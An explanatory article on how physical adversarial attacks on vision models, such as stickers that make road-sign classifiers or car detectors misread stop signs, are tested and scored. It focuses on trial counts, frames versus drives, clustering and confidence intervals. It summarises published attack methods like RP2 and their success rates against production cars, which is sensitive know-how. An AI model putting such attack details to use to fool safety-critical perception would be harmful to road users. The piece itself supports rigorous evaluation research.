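# Trial counts, statistical reporting and selective demonstration in physical adversarial attack research

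## How physical attacks are tested and scored

A physical adversarial attack uses an object or pattern placed in a real scene, such as stickers on a stop sign or a shirt with an odd print, to make a computer vision model err when a camera captures it. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 150 papers on such attacks and related work. The usual evidence in this literature is an attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The strength of this evidence depends on what the experimenters counted as an attempt, how many attempts they made, what they compared the result with and what they left out. The field has no agreed rules for these choices. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), which collected 69 papers, listed a uniform physical test criterion as an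 open problem.

### Adversarial examples and printed patches

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model give the wrong output. Early examples were digital, with pixel values changed too slightly for a person to notice. Making these changes requires an attacker who can write directly to the model's input. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* that an attacker with that much access could simply swap in a different image.

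Printing an attack removes the need for access to the system's digital input. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) traces the idea to experiments in which altered images still caused errors after researchers had printed them and photographed the prints. Physical attacks tend to be conspicuous, as *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes, because printing or photographing an image erases changes of a few brightness levels, and the pattern has to keep working as lighting, pose and distance change. Many take the form of a patch, a printed shape, usually a regular one, that covers part of the scene. A sticker also covers part of the scene but follows the surface under it.

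### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes one image and returns one label with a confidence score. It does not locate objects, so a person or another program must first crop the sign out of the photograph. A detector takes the whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score.

Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, which a pattern can fool by raising the score of one wrong label above that of the right one. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains the difficulty using YOLO v2, a leading detector of the time. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells, proposes five boxes in each (1,805 in all) and discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. To hide a stop sign, the pattern has to keep the stop-sign score below the threshold in every box, wherever the sign appears in the image.

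The experimenter chooses the detection threshold, and that choice affects the result. Eykholt and colleagues lowered it from YOLO v2's default of 25% to 10%, which makes it harder for a sticker to hide a sign from the detector. At 50%, the same sticker would succeed more often, but the detector would also miss more clean signs.

### One physical test from start to finish

The best-known stop-sign attack is a useful example, though dated. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published it in 2018 at the computer vision conference CVPR, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The group's preprint from a year earlier (Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gives the counts behind the percentages. The attack targeted two classifiers. LISA-CNN sorted 32-by-32-pixel images into 17 kinds of US road sign and was right on 91% of its test set. GTSRB-CNN, which the group trained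 on German signs with US stop signs swapped in, was right on about 95%.

The group took 34 photographs of the sign at different angles and distances and in different light. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), then searched for a pattern that would raise the average score of a chosen wrong label, "Speed Limit 45", across the photographs. It also penalised large changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a mask kept the pattern on the face of the sign.

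The group then made the attacks with paper and scissors. For the poster version, they printed a full 30-inch sign, cut out the octagon and laid it over a real one. For the sticker version, they cut only the altered regions out of the print and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil. White areas looked too dull on ordinary paper, and the blocks blurred into their surroundings at a distance, so the group switched to photo paper and made the stickers larger than the algorithm had specified.

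In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each pattern once from each of 15 positions: five angles at 5 feet, three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and straight on at 25, 30 and 40 feet. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming from about 250 feet away until the car had passed. A team member held the sign in a mostly empty parking lot. They kept every tenth frame from two consecutive recordings because they reasoned that a self-driving car would probably classify only some frames and take a majority vote. They also tried every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change.

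Before running the classifier, the group cropped each picture by hand to match the clean images RP2 had used. When they later cropped roughly at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate of the best stickers fell from 100% to an average of 70% on LISA-CNN, and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

The group mainly measured targeted success, which requires the classifier to output the attacker's chosen label. Untargeted success accepts any wrong label. Stickers spelling "LOVE HATE" produced a wrong label in 11 of 15 images, but one of those labels was "Yield" rather than the target, so the targeted count was 10. As a control, the group counted an image only if the classifier had correctly labelled a sign without stickers from the same position. The classifier labelled these clean signs correctly every time.

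| Test | Classifier | Pattern | Target label reached | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | LISA-CNN | Stop sign poster with a faded look | 15 of 15 images | 100% |
| Stationary | LISA-CNN | Right Turn poster with a faded arrow | 11 of 15 images | 73.3% |
| Stationary | LISA-CNN | "LOVE HATE" stickers | 10 of 15 images | 66.7% |
| Stationary | LISA-CNN | Black and white block stickers | 15 of 15 images | 100% |
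| Stationary | GTSRB-CNN | Block stickers | 12 of 15 images | 80% |
| Drive-by | LISA-CNN | Stop sign poster with a faded look | 37 of 37 frames | 100% |
| Drive-by | LISA-CNN | Block stickers | 28 of 33 frames | 84.8% |
| Drive-by | GTSRB-CNN | Block stickers | 28 of 32 frames | 87.5% |

The conference paper's abstract gives two of these figures, 100% of lab images and 84.8% of frames from the moving car, both for the block stickers on LISA-CNN. It omits the 15 and the 33.

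Four of the five misses for the "LOVE HATE" stickers came at 5 feet, and the drive-by misses for the block stickers came when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues argued that these late misses hardly matter, since a car that close can no longer stop in time. Their argument seems fair for a car that acts on recent frames, and readers can judge it because the preprint includes the distances of the misses.

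Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the finding stated in its title and thanked the stop-sign group for sharing its data. By 2018 that group had stickers that made YOLO v2 miss the stop sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, and drove four production car models past the resulting signs.

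### What a digital test does differently

A digital test starts with the same optimisation. A program then pastes the pattern into stored images, runs the model on each and counts the errors. Nobody prints or photographs anything, so a thousand more attempts take very little extra work, and anyone with the files can repeat the test exactly. Researchers also usually use digital tests to measure robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right under the strongest attack that a stated limit allows.

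The difference in scale can be large within a single paper. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which studies printed decals seen from almost directly overhead, draws its results from 2,534 held-out instances, while its physical evaluation used die-cast model vehicles on private property. The paper also lists four faults found while building the physical pipeline. In one, the software replaced the camera's real field of view with an assumed one. In another, the capture plan reported a decal size from a configuration file instead of the patch's actual size. All four produced plausible but wrong numbers and no error message. A physical test has more places where such mistakes can go unnoticed, and an odd result is hard to spot in a small number of attempts.

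Digital scores do not measure how well an attack works in the physical world. According to *TRAP* (2026), a patch optimised only on screen generally stops working once printed, because the printer, camera and light all shift its colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) identifies another cause. In a digital scene, only the patch changes from one image to the next, whereas in front of a real camera most of the pixels change. The paper concludes that the optimisation itself has to take place in the physical world. *TRAP* uses a less demanding method, training a small network on photographs of a printed colour board to predict the colour shift. Some loss may remain even after such corrections. In *SABER* (2025), an attack on detectors that combine several camera views, the printed object still caused errors, but the effect was weaker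 than in simulation.

### Why a rate from few attempts is uncertain

If a sticker works nine times in ten, it will succeed in all of 15 independent photographs about one time in five, so a score of 15 out of 15 is weak evidence that it never fails. Three successes in three attempts are even weaker evidence, because a sticker that works half the time will get that score one time in eight.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a reported success rate as a range. At the usual 95% level, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way over many repeated studies would contain the true rate. For 15 successes in 15 attempts, one standard method gives an interval of roughly 78% to 100%, though other methods give somewhat different results at such small counts. Reporting a rate as 66.67% implies more precision than 15 images can support, because a different result on one image would change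 the rate by almost seven percentage points.

Reporting counts also makes mistakes visible. The 2017 preprint states that 33.7% of the 15 Right Turn images were classified as "Added Lane", but no whole number of images out of 15 gives that percentage. Its table shows three such images, which is 20%.

These calculations all assume independent trials, whose outcomes are not linked by a shared scene, object, light or moment. Thirty-three frames from two drives past one sign are not independent. If the afternoon sun made the stickers more effective, it did so in all the frames, and an interval computed as if they were 33 separate attempts will be too narrow.

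### Four ways a reported rate can mislead

An attack's success rate may be measured in the wrong unit for the claim it supports. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an attack on detectors, defines success rate as the share of video frames in which the attack worked, and much of the field does something similar. But a driver cares whether the car registers the sign at all on the way past. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars, once they had detected a sign, kept it in memory until they had driven by, so a sticker that hides the sign in most frames can still fail on every drive. Later accounts also tend to omit the unit. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports the 2017 stop-sign work as "attack efficacy exceeding 80% during practical field evaluations", without mentioning frames or how many there were.

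Tests of physical attacks may include too few trials to support the success rates they report. Wang and colleagues ran each of their 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times, and wrote that earlier work had run each test once. Two combinations succeeded on all three runs and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the average was 51.6% when attacks were tested on models they were not built for. Three successes in three runs are good evidence that a sticker can work on a particular car, but poor evidence for the reported 100% success rate.

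Testing whether an optimised pattern caused the model to misread a sign requires a control with a plain sticker of equal area in the same place. Photographs of the clean sign show only that the model normally reads it correctly from that spot, and any black and white rectangles of that size might have caused the same error.

Selection means choosing which frames, conditions, objects or runs to report after seeing the results. It is the hardest of the four to detect from outside. Some selection is ordinary engineering. Evtimov and colleagues changed the paper and enlarged the stickers when the early ones underperformed, and wrote openly that these adjustments "led to the reported attack success rates". This becomes a problem if the adjusting and the final scoring use the same positions, because the success rate then partly reflects how well the sticker fits those positions. The most extreme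 form of selection is a demonstration, a photograph or clip that shows the attack working but gives no count of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

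## What counts as one trial

Suppose a team prints one altered stop sign and films it from one car on two drives, collecting 600 frames. The team could count each sign, car, drive or frame as one trial when it calculates its success rate. The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim.

| Unit | What one more of it adds | What many of them can support |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Another image of nearly the same view | How often the model erred in this footage |
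| Run | Another complete attempt with the same object and system | How reliably this object works on this system in this place |
| Scene | A new arrangement of place, light, distance and angle | Whether the effect holds when conditions change |
| Printed object | Another copy, or a new pattern from the same method | Whether the result depended on one lucky print or pattern |
| Vehicle | Another car with its own camera and software | Whether the attack works on cars in general |
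| Model | Another trained network | Whether the attack carries over to other networks |

Biologists have the same problem with litters, animals and cells. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish the entity a conclusion is about, the entity researchers independently assign to a treatment, and the entity they measure. The sample size is the number of independently assigned entities. Weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten data points but no real evidence that male mice have heavier brains, because the experiment includes only one mouse of each sex. Treating those ten data points as ten independent samples is called pseudoreplication. In a random sample of 200 animal studies, Lazic and his co-authors found pseudoreplication in 46%, and another 32% gave too little information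 to tell.

Physical attack papers sometimes combine different units, such as photographs and models, in one count. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a defence raised correct readings of a stickered sign from 6 of 16 cases to 12 of 16. The 16 cases come from photographs taken at four distances, each classified by four models. Testing four models gives some evidence that the defence helps more than one network. But the cases all involve the same sign, and glare at one distance could spoil four of them.

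A broad claim needs to be tested on several examples of whatever it generalises about. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), which covers robot hands, makes the point that a claim that a robot can handle unseen objects should be judged by the number of objects tested, however many times the robot tries each one. Similarly, a hundred drives past one sticker measure how reliable that sticker is, but a claim about the method that produced it needs tests on several stickers.

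Runs can also affect each other. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove each car past an altered sign ten times and counted a success when the wrong sign appeared on the car's display. After every drive, they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, a sign stored during one drive could have determined the result of the next.

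### Why frames are not independent trials

Consecutive frames show almost the same picture. *Pack and Detect* (2018) measured this in 555 videos from a standard dataset. From one frame to the next, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4% on average (shared area divided by combined area).

The number of frames also depends partly on the camera's frame rate. For *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency vehicle lights disturb detectors, researchers filmed a parked car for 30 seconds at 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames per second. The range of the detector's confidence scores stayed the same. Filming at 120 frames per second yields 3,600 frames, compared with 720 at 24, so a team could collect five times as many frames and learn almost nothing more about its attack. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) makes the same point about network research, where a million packets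 from one run are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends counting at the level where the experimental conditions are independently redrawn.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike the frames from one scene are, as the share of total variation that lies between scenes. If an attack always works in some scenes and always fails in the others, the ICC is 1, and a second frame from the same scene adds no information. If frames from the same scene are no more alike than frames from different scenes, the ICC is 0, and each frame counts as a separate trial.

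For m frames per scene, the design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect. Even a small ICC matters when m is large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, which is about medical trials that randomise whole groups of people, gives an example with an ICC of only 0.01. With 1,000 observations per group, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) is about 3.3 times what the naive calculation gives.

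### Ten thousand frames of a vase

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, reported both the number of scenes and the number of frames per scene for a physical attack. They tried to hide a green vase from the detector YOLOv2 with two-inch square patches mounted on a sheet of Plexiglas between the camera and the vase. They tested 20 scenes, combining five distances between the vase and the sheet, two patch positions and two light bulbs, and kept the camera settings and background constant. In each scene, a script captured 500 frames, and YOLOv2 processed each one separately.

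The experiment tested three optimised patches and, as a control, a plain white square. The table gives the number of frames, out of 500, in which YOLOv2 detected the vase with the white square in place.

| Patch position and bulb | 1 inch | 5 inches | 10 inches | 15 inches | 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, halogen | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre, LED | 500 | 500 | 456 | 0 | 0 |
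| Right of centre, halogen | 479 | 313 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right of centre, LED | 500 | 500 | 500 | 490 | 120 |

In 17 of the 20 scenes, YOLOv2 either detected the vase in at least 479 frames or missed it in at least 499. Overall, it missed the vase in 4,641 of 10,000 frames.

The 20 scene rates have a variance of 0.232, while the average variance between frames within a scene is 0.028. The ICC is therefore about 0.232 / (0.232 + 0.028), or 0.89. With 500 frames per scene, the design effect is about 446, so the 10,000 frames carry as much information as about 22 independent trials. Ten frames per scene would also have given about 22, and one frame per scene would have given 20.

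The 95% confidence interval is 45.4% to 47.4% if all 10,000 frames are treated as independent, but 24% to 69% if each of the 20 scene rates is treated as one observation.

Even a count of 20 is generous, because the experiment has only ten placements of the white square. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero left each patch untouched under both bulbs. Lazic and colleagues require researchers to apply a treatment separately to each unit, so that a mistake in one application affects only one result. Here, a slightly crooked square would have affected 1,000 frames. Averaging the results from the two bulbs for each placement widens the interval to 18–75%.

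These wider intervals are calculated as if the scenes were a random sample from a larger set, but the researchers chose the scenes to fill a grid. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explicitly makes a similar assumption for language model tests, that the questions come from an unseen "super-population". *GYROval* (2026), also on language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that whether to adjust for groups depends on how researchers sampled the groups and assigned the treatments, and that correlation within groups does not settle the question by itself.

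For the vase, the right interval therefore depends on the question. If the camera took another 500 frames of each scene with nothing moved, the overall rate would probably change by no more than about 0.3 percentage points, assuming that only random noise separates the frames within a scene. Few people would ask about that case, however. The scene-level interval is a rough guide to how often the white square would hide the vase in other arrangements of the same kind. It is rough partly because the scenes differ in systematic ways. The square hid the vase in 64% of frames under the halogen bulb and 29% under the LED, so a different mix of lighting would have changed the average. None of these intervals covers other vases, cameras or detectors, because the experiment had only one of each.

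### Comparing two patches

The choice of unit can also change which patch seems better. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero scored each patch by how much it lowered the detection rate compared with no patch. Their "Composite" patch, optimised on images from two datasets, scored 0.536, while an otherwise similar patch optimised only on ImageNet images scored 0.424.

Part of this gap comes from counting detections instead of frames. In one scene with the ImageNet patch, YOLOv2 drew two boxes on the vase in nearly every frame, and the table lists 955 detections from 500 frames. The published score of 0.424 includes all 955. Counting each frame once raises it to about 0.47.

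The remaining difference is about 6.7 percentage points. Its margin of error is 1.2 points if each frame counts as a trial, which makes the Composite patch look clearly better, but 13 points if each scene does, in which case either patch could be better.

The margin would be even larger, about 27 points, if the researchers had tested the two patches in unrelated scenes. They tested both patches in the same 20 scenes, so an analyst can subtract one patch's result from the other's in each scene, which removes much of the variation that the scenes cause. Miller recommends the same paired comparison for language models that have answered the same questions.

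### When a car remembers the sign

Even a precise per-frame success rate can be a poor guide to how often a car will miss a sign. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in half of all frames. If it works throughout half of the drives and fails throughout the rest, the car will miss the sign on half of the drives. If it instead works for half of every drive, a car that needs to detect the sign only briefly will never miss it.

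Wang and colleagues showed a sign for one second to the three production cars that keep signs in memory. The cars still had it stored after it had been out of sight for 60 seconds.

The researchers' simple model of this memory divides the approach to a sign into m segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store the sign. Let x be the chance that the attack works in any one segment. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work in every segment, which has a chance of x^m. To make the car register a fake sign, it has to work only once, which has a chance of 1 − (1 − x)^m. For x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one 97%.

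Wang and colleagues then applied a version of this formula to printed stop-sign attacks. They measured each attack outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres, on the model it was designed for, and used the share of fooled frames in each five-metre stretch as the chance of success there. RP2, the stop-sign attack by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, fooled YOLO v2 in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For two later attacks, the success rate dropped from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% for the whole approach, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. A version of the 87.1% attack that creates a fake sign fooled the model in about a third as many frames, but its calculated chance of success was 87.6%.

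The 6.6% was calculated from frame rates rather than measured by driving a car past the sign. It averages over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. Putting RP2's rates into the formula gives practically zero for the shortest memory time and about 20% for the longest at 35 mph. The 6.6% therefore depends heavily on how quickly a car stores a sign, and the researchers could only put bounds on that time.

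The formula also multiplies the segment rates together, which assumes that segments succeed or fail independently. Shared sunlight, print quality or camera exposure would break this assumption. Suppose the light makes the sticker more effective on half of the drives, so that x is 0.9, and less effective on the others, so that x is 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but with five segments the chance of hiding the sign rises from 3% to 30%, and the chance of faking one falls from 97% to 70%. If all the segments of a drive succeed or fail together, both chances are 50%.

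The vase experiment allows a rough test of the formula. Each combination of bulb and patch position has five distances, which can stand in for five segments. For the Composite patch, averaging the hiding rate at each distance over the four combinations and then multiplying the five averages, as the formula does, gives a 23% chance of hiding the vase at every distance. Multiplying within each combination first and then averaging gives 38%. The formula gives too low a figure because the patch did well under the halogen bulb at most distances and badly under the LED at several. Four combinations are too few to estimate the size of the error for road signs, but shared lighting would be expected to cause an error in this direction.

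The drives in real cars don't show whether segments were independent or had shared causes. All three runs agreed in each of Wang and colleagues' 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Shared causes would produce this agreement, but so would independent segments if the overall chance of hiding the sign was close to 0 or 1 in each combination.

Most of this doubt doesn't affect the finding about RP2. An attack can't hide a sign for a whole approach more often than it hides the sign in the segment where it performs worst, and in that segment RP2 fooled the model in only 10.0% of frames. If a brief detection there is enough for the car to store the sign, RP2 can succeed in at most 10% of approaches, however the segments depend on each other. The limit would be higher for a car that must detect the sign for longer before storing it.

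Object tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames, creates a similar gap between an attack's per-frame success rate and its outcome. A tracker typically drops an object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of consecutive frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a limit of 60 frames and equates reliably defeating the tracker with a per-frame success rate above 98.3%. Even that rate may be too low, because if frames were independent, an attack that worked in 98.3% of them would work in every frame of a given 60-frame stretch only about 36% of the time.

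Streak lengths are more useful here than an average because a reader can compare them directly with a tracker's limit on consecutive missed frames. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors, reports that YOLO v2 lost the pedestrian for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29.

### How to analyse grouped frames

The simplest remedy is to calculate one success rate for each scene or run and treat those rates as the data. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on detecting violence in video, follows this rule by using frame-level statistics only for description and basing all its formal comparisons on whole videos.

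A cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling. For the white square, an analyst would draw 20 scenes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keep all 500 frames of each scene drawn. They would then calculate the success rate, repeat the process several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a language model paper, stresses that analysts must never resample individual rows, because that treats correlated rows as independent.

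For the white square, this method gives a standard error of 10.5 percentage points, about 21 times the naive figure. A formula Miller recommends for grouped test questions gives nearly the same result. Miller's largest correction on real language model tests was about threefold, for a reading test with several questions per passage.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero also used a bootstrap, but they described their 68% intervals as roughly two standard deviations. A 68% interval corresponds to about one, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

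Sometimes a paper gives only the total. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* kept an overall rate for 670 generated answers but not the individual judgements, so it calculated the interval as if there had been 52 trials, one for each prompt. Readers can do the same with published attacks by counting each recording as one trial. In the best-known drive-by test, the block stickers fooled the classifier in 28 of 33 frames from two recordings. A standard method gives an interval of 69% to 93% if the frames are the trials and roughly 25% to 99% if the recordings are.

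With so few groups, no method works very well. According to *GYROval*, which draws on a guide by Cameron and Miller, standard corrections for clustering tend to understate uncertainty with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. The vase experiment is in this range, with 20 scenes. Its bootstrap interval would be about 26% to 67%, slightly narrower than the 24% to 69% from a method that allows for the small number of scenes.

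A mixed model is useful when several things vary at once. It estimates the effects of known factors, such as distance and lighting, and includes a random offset for each scene or placement. It can also handle nested groups, such as frames within drives and drives within days, and drives of different lengths. But if most scenes contain only successes or only failures, the estimated size of the offsets depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

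None of these methods can replace missing repetitions, and Lazic and colleagues point out that even a clever analysis cannot make up for repeating the wrong thing. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero set up each patch arrangement once, so no statistical model can separate the effect of moving the vase to 15 inches from the effect of how the patch happened to sit that time. Taking the patch off and putting it back several times would have helped far more than extra frames. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) includes a sample report with this kind of repetition, in which researchers tested two robot control programs twice from each of ten starting arrangements and stated both the number of arrangements and the number of repetitions.

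### When frame rates are the right measure

Some systems do act on single images. If a gate camera takes one photograph of each arriving car, the relevant success rate is the share of photographs on which the attack works. The photographs are also much closer to independent trials, because each shows a separate arrival.

A per-frame success rate also suits questions about time, such as how much of the time a patterned shirt hides its wearer during a walk. An occasional detection lowers this rate only slightly, so the rate would be misleading for a system that raises an alarm at the first detection.

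Frame rates are useful during development too, because they show partial progress that a pass-or-fail result for each drive would hide. A new pattern might raise the frame rate from 40% to 70% and still fail on every drive. Wang and colleagues say they don't dispute the value of frame-level measures, and their own formula takes frame rates as input.

In each of these cases, a team can calculate the rate from frames and its uncertainty from larger units. With ten drives past a sign, for example, the team could report the share of all frames in which the sticker worked and calculate the uncertainty interval from the ten drive averages.

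## How many trials papers run and how uncertain the results are

More independent trials make a success rate more precise, but physical trials are slow, and some published results come from a single run. No one appears to have published an audit of trial counts across the field. Wei and colleagues note that published results are also hard to reproduce because details such as print quality differ between teams.

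### Trial counts in seven papers

The table below covers only a chosen sample of papers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained one patch against two detectors at once so that it would also fool others. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera) studies decals seen from above. FTE (2022) and DM (2024) are attacks on traffic sign recognition, and their rows cover only the tests on production cars. Those two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who confirmed with the original teams that each team had tried its attack once.

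| Paper | Unit scored | Objects, runs and frames | Measure of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues (2017), stationary test | Photograph | 5 patterns, 15 photographs of each | None |
| Evtimov and colleagues (2017), drive-by test | Frame | 3 patterns, 2 drives and 32 to 37 frames for each | None |
| Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) | Frame | 3 patches, 20 scenes and 10,000 frames for each | 68% bootstrap intervals |
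| FTE (2022) | Run | 1 unidentified car model, 1 run per attack | One run has no variance |
| DM (2024) | Run | 1 Tesla model, 1 run per attack | One run has no variance |
| Wang and colleagues | Drive | 12 altered signs, 4 car models, 90 drives | Four significance tests, each on all 90 drives combined |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Pair of photographs | 1 decal design, 2 model vehicles, 7 poses, 21 eligible pairs | Upper bound on the success rate |
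| Zhu and colleagues | Not stated | Example pictures, no counts | None |

Zhu and colleagues report their digital results to two decimal places. Their physical section has before-and-after pictures of vehicles outdoors, vehicles among pedestrians and people indoors. They write that the patch "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in the real world, but they give no rate and no number of objects, runs or frames, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

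Some recent teams have run more trials. The *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* (2025), for example, reports ten drives per car. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) consider dense physical repetition laborious and often unsafe, so they instead rebuilt 87 real scenes from two existing datasets as 3D models and rendered more than 2,400 images of each scene with a patch in place. These images can show in detail how a patch performs across one scene. There is less evidence that the renders behave like photographs, because the comparison with physical patches covered only seven scenes.

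### Intervals for small counts

The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks uses a normal approximation. If an attack succeeds in a share p̂ of n independent trials, the 95% interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The formula works reasonably well for 50 successes in 100 trials, but it fails at 0% and 100% because it estimates random variation from the observed rate. After three successes in three trials, p̂ is 1, so the term under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Three thousand successes in 3,000 trials would give the same interval. Near 0% or 100%, the formula can also give impossible values, such as an upper limit of 106% for 14 successes in 15 trials.

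The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, avoids the approximation. It excludes a true success rate if a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time at that rate. If the true rate is p, three successes in three trials occur with probability p³, so the lower limit for that result is the rate at which p³ = 0.025, which is 29%.

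The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂. It contains every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) of p̂, where n is the number of trials. If all n trials succeed, the lower limit is n / (n + 3.84).

| Result | Textbook normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
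| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% | 0% to 71% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 50 of 100 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |
| 0 of n | 0% to 0% | 0 to 3.84 / (n + 3.84) | 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n) |

The choice between Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals hardly matters with 100 trials, but with three the Clopper–Pearson interval is noticeably wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true success rate. Wilson intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. For example, a sticker that works 43% of the time would succeed in all three trials about 8% of the time, yet the Wilson interval for that result excludes 43%. The Clopper–Pearson interval therefore seems safer for very small counts, particularly for claims that an attack does not work.

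*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), recommends either of these intervals when a rate is close to 0 or 1. It also warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. The Wilson intervals for those results are 39% to 78% and 48% to 85%, so a patch with 14 successes in 20 trials has not been shown to beat one with 12.

For an attack that never succeeds, often the only useful number is an upper bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

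upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The one-sided bound for 0 of 3 is 63%, while the two-sided interval in the previous table reaches 71%. The one-sided bound puts all of the 5% error on one side, and the two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each. The difference is large at small counts, so a paper should state which one it uses.

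Digital attack papers can use the same formulas with far more data. *ARMOR++* (2026), on attacks against fake-image detectors, uses Wilson intervals for success rates on two sets of about 700 images. With 713 images and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points. The researchers ran each attack three times with different random seeds, then took a majority vote for each image so that the sample size stayed at 713.

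All of these intervals assume independent trials, which physical tests often lack.

### Ninety drives in four cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks designed to hide signs: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised each attack against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as stand-ins (surrogate models), then tested whether it also worked on the cars. They made a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign for each combination of attack and surrogate, giving 12 altered signs.

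Two of the four car models could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs; one, C2, could read both. This made five pairings of car and sign. Each pairing was tested with six altered signs, making 30 combinations, and the team drove each combination three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting farther away than each car could normally detect the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

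All six successful drives involved C2 and a stop sign. RP2 built on Faster R-CNN succeeded three times out of three, as did SIB built on YOLO v5.

The overall success rate of 6.67% averages combinations that differ greatly. If every drive had a 6.67% chance of success, the chance that any of the 30 combinations would succeed in all three drives would be less than 1%. The overall rate also depends heavily on which combinations the team chose to include. The success rate is 16.7% among the 12 stop-sign combinations and 33.3% among the six for C2's stop sign.

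Wang and colleagues describe the 51.6% average from the original papers as almost ten times higher than the 6.67%. That average combines rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, all measured on academic models. When the team tested its own versions of the attacks on six other academic models, RP2 fooled 42.6% of frames and FTE only 35.7%. The average for all three attacks was 39.1% of frames, so part of the gap appears even when no car is involved.

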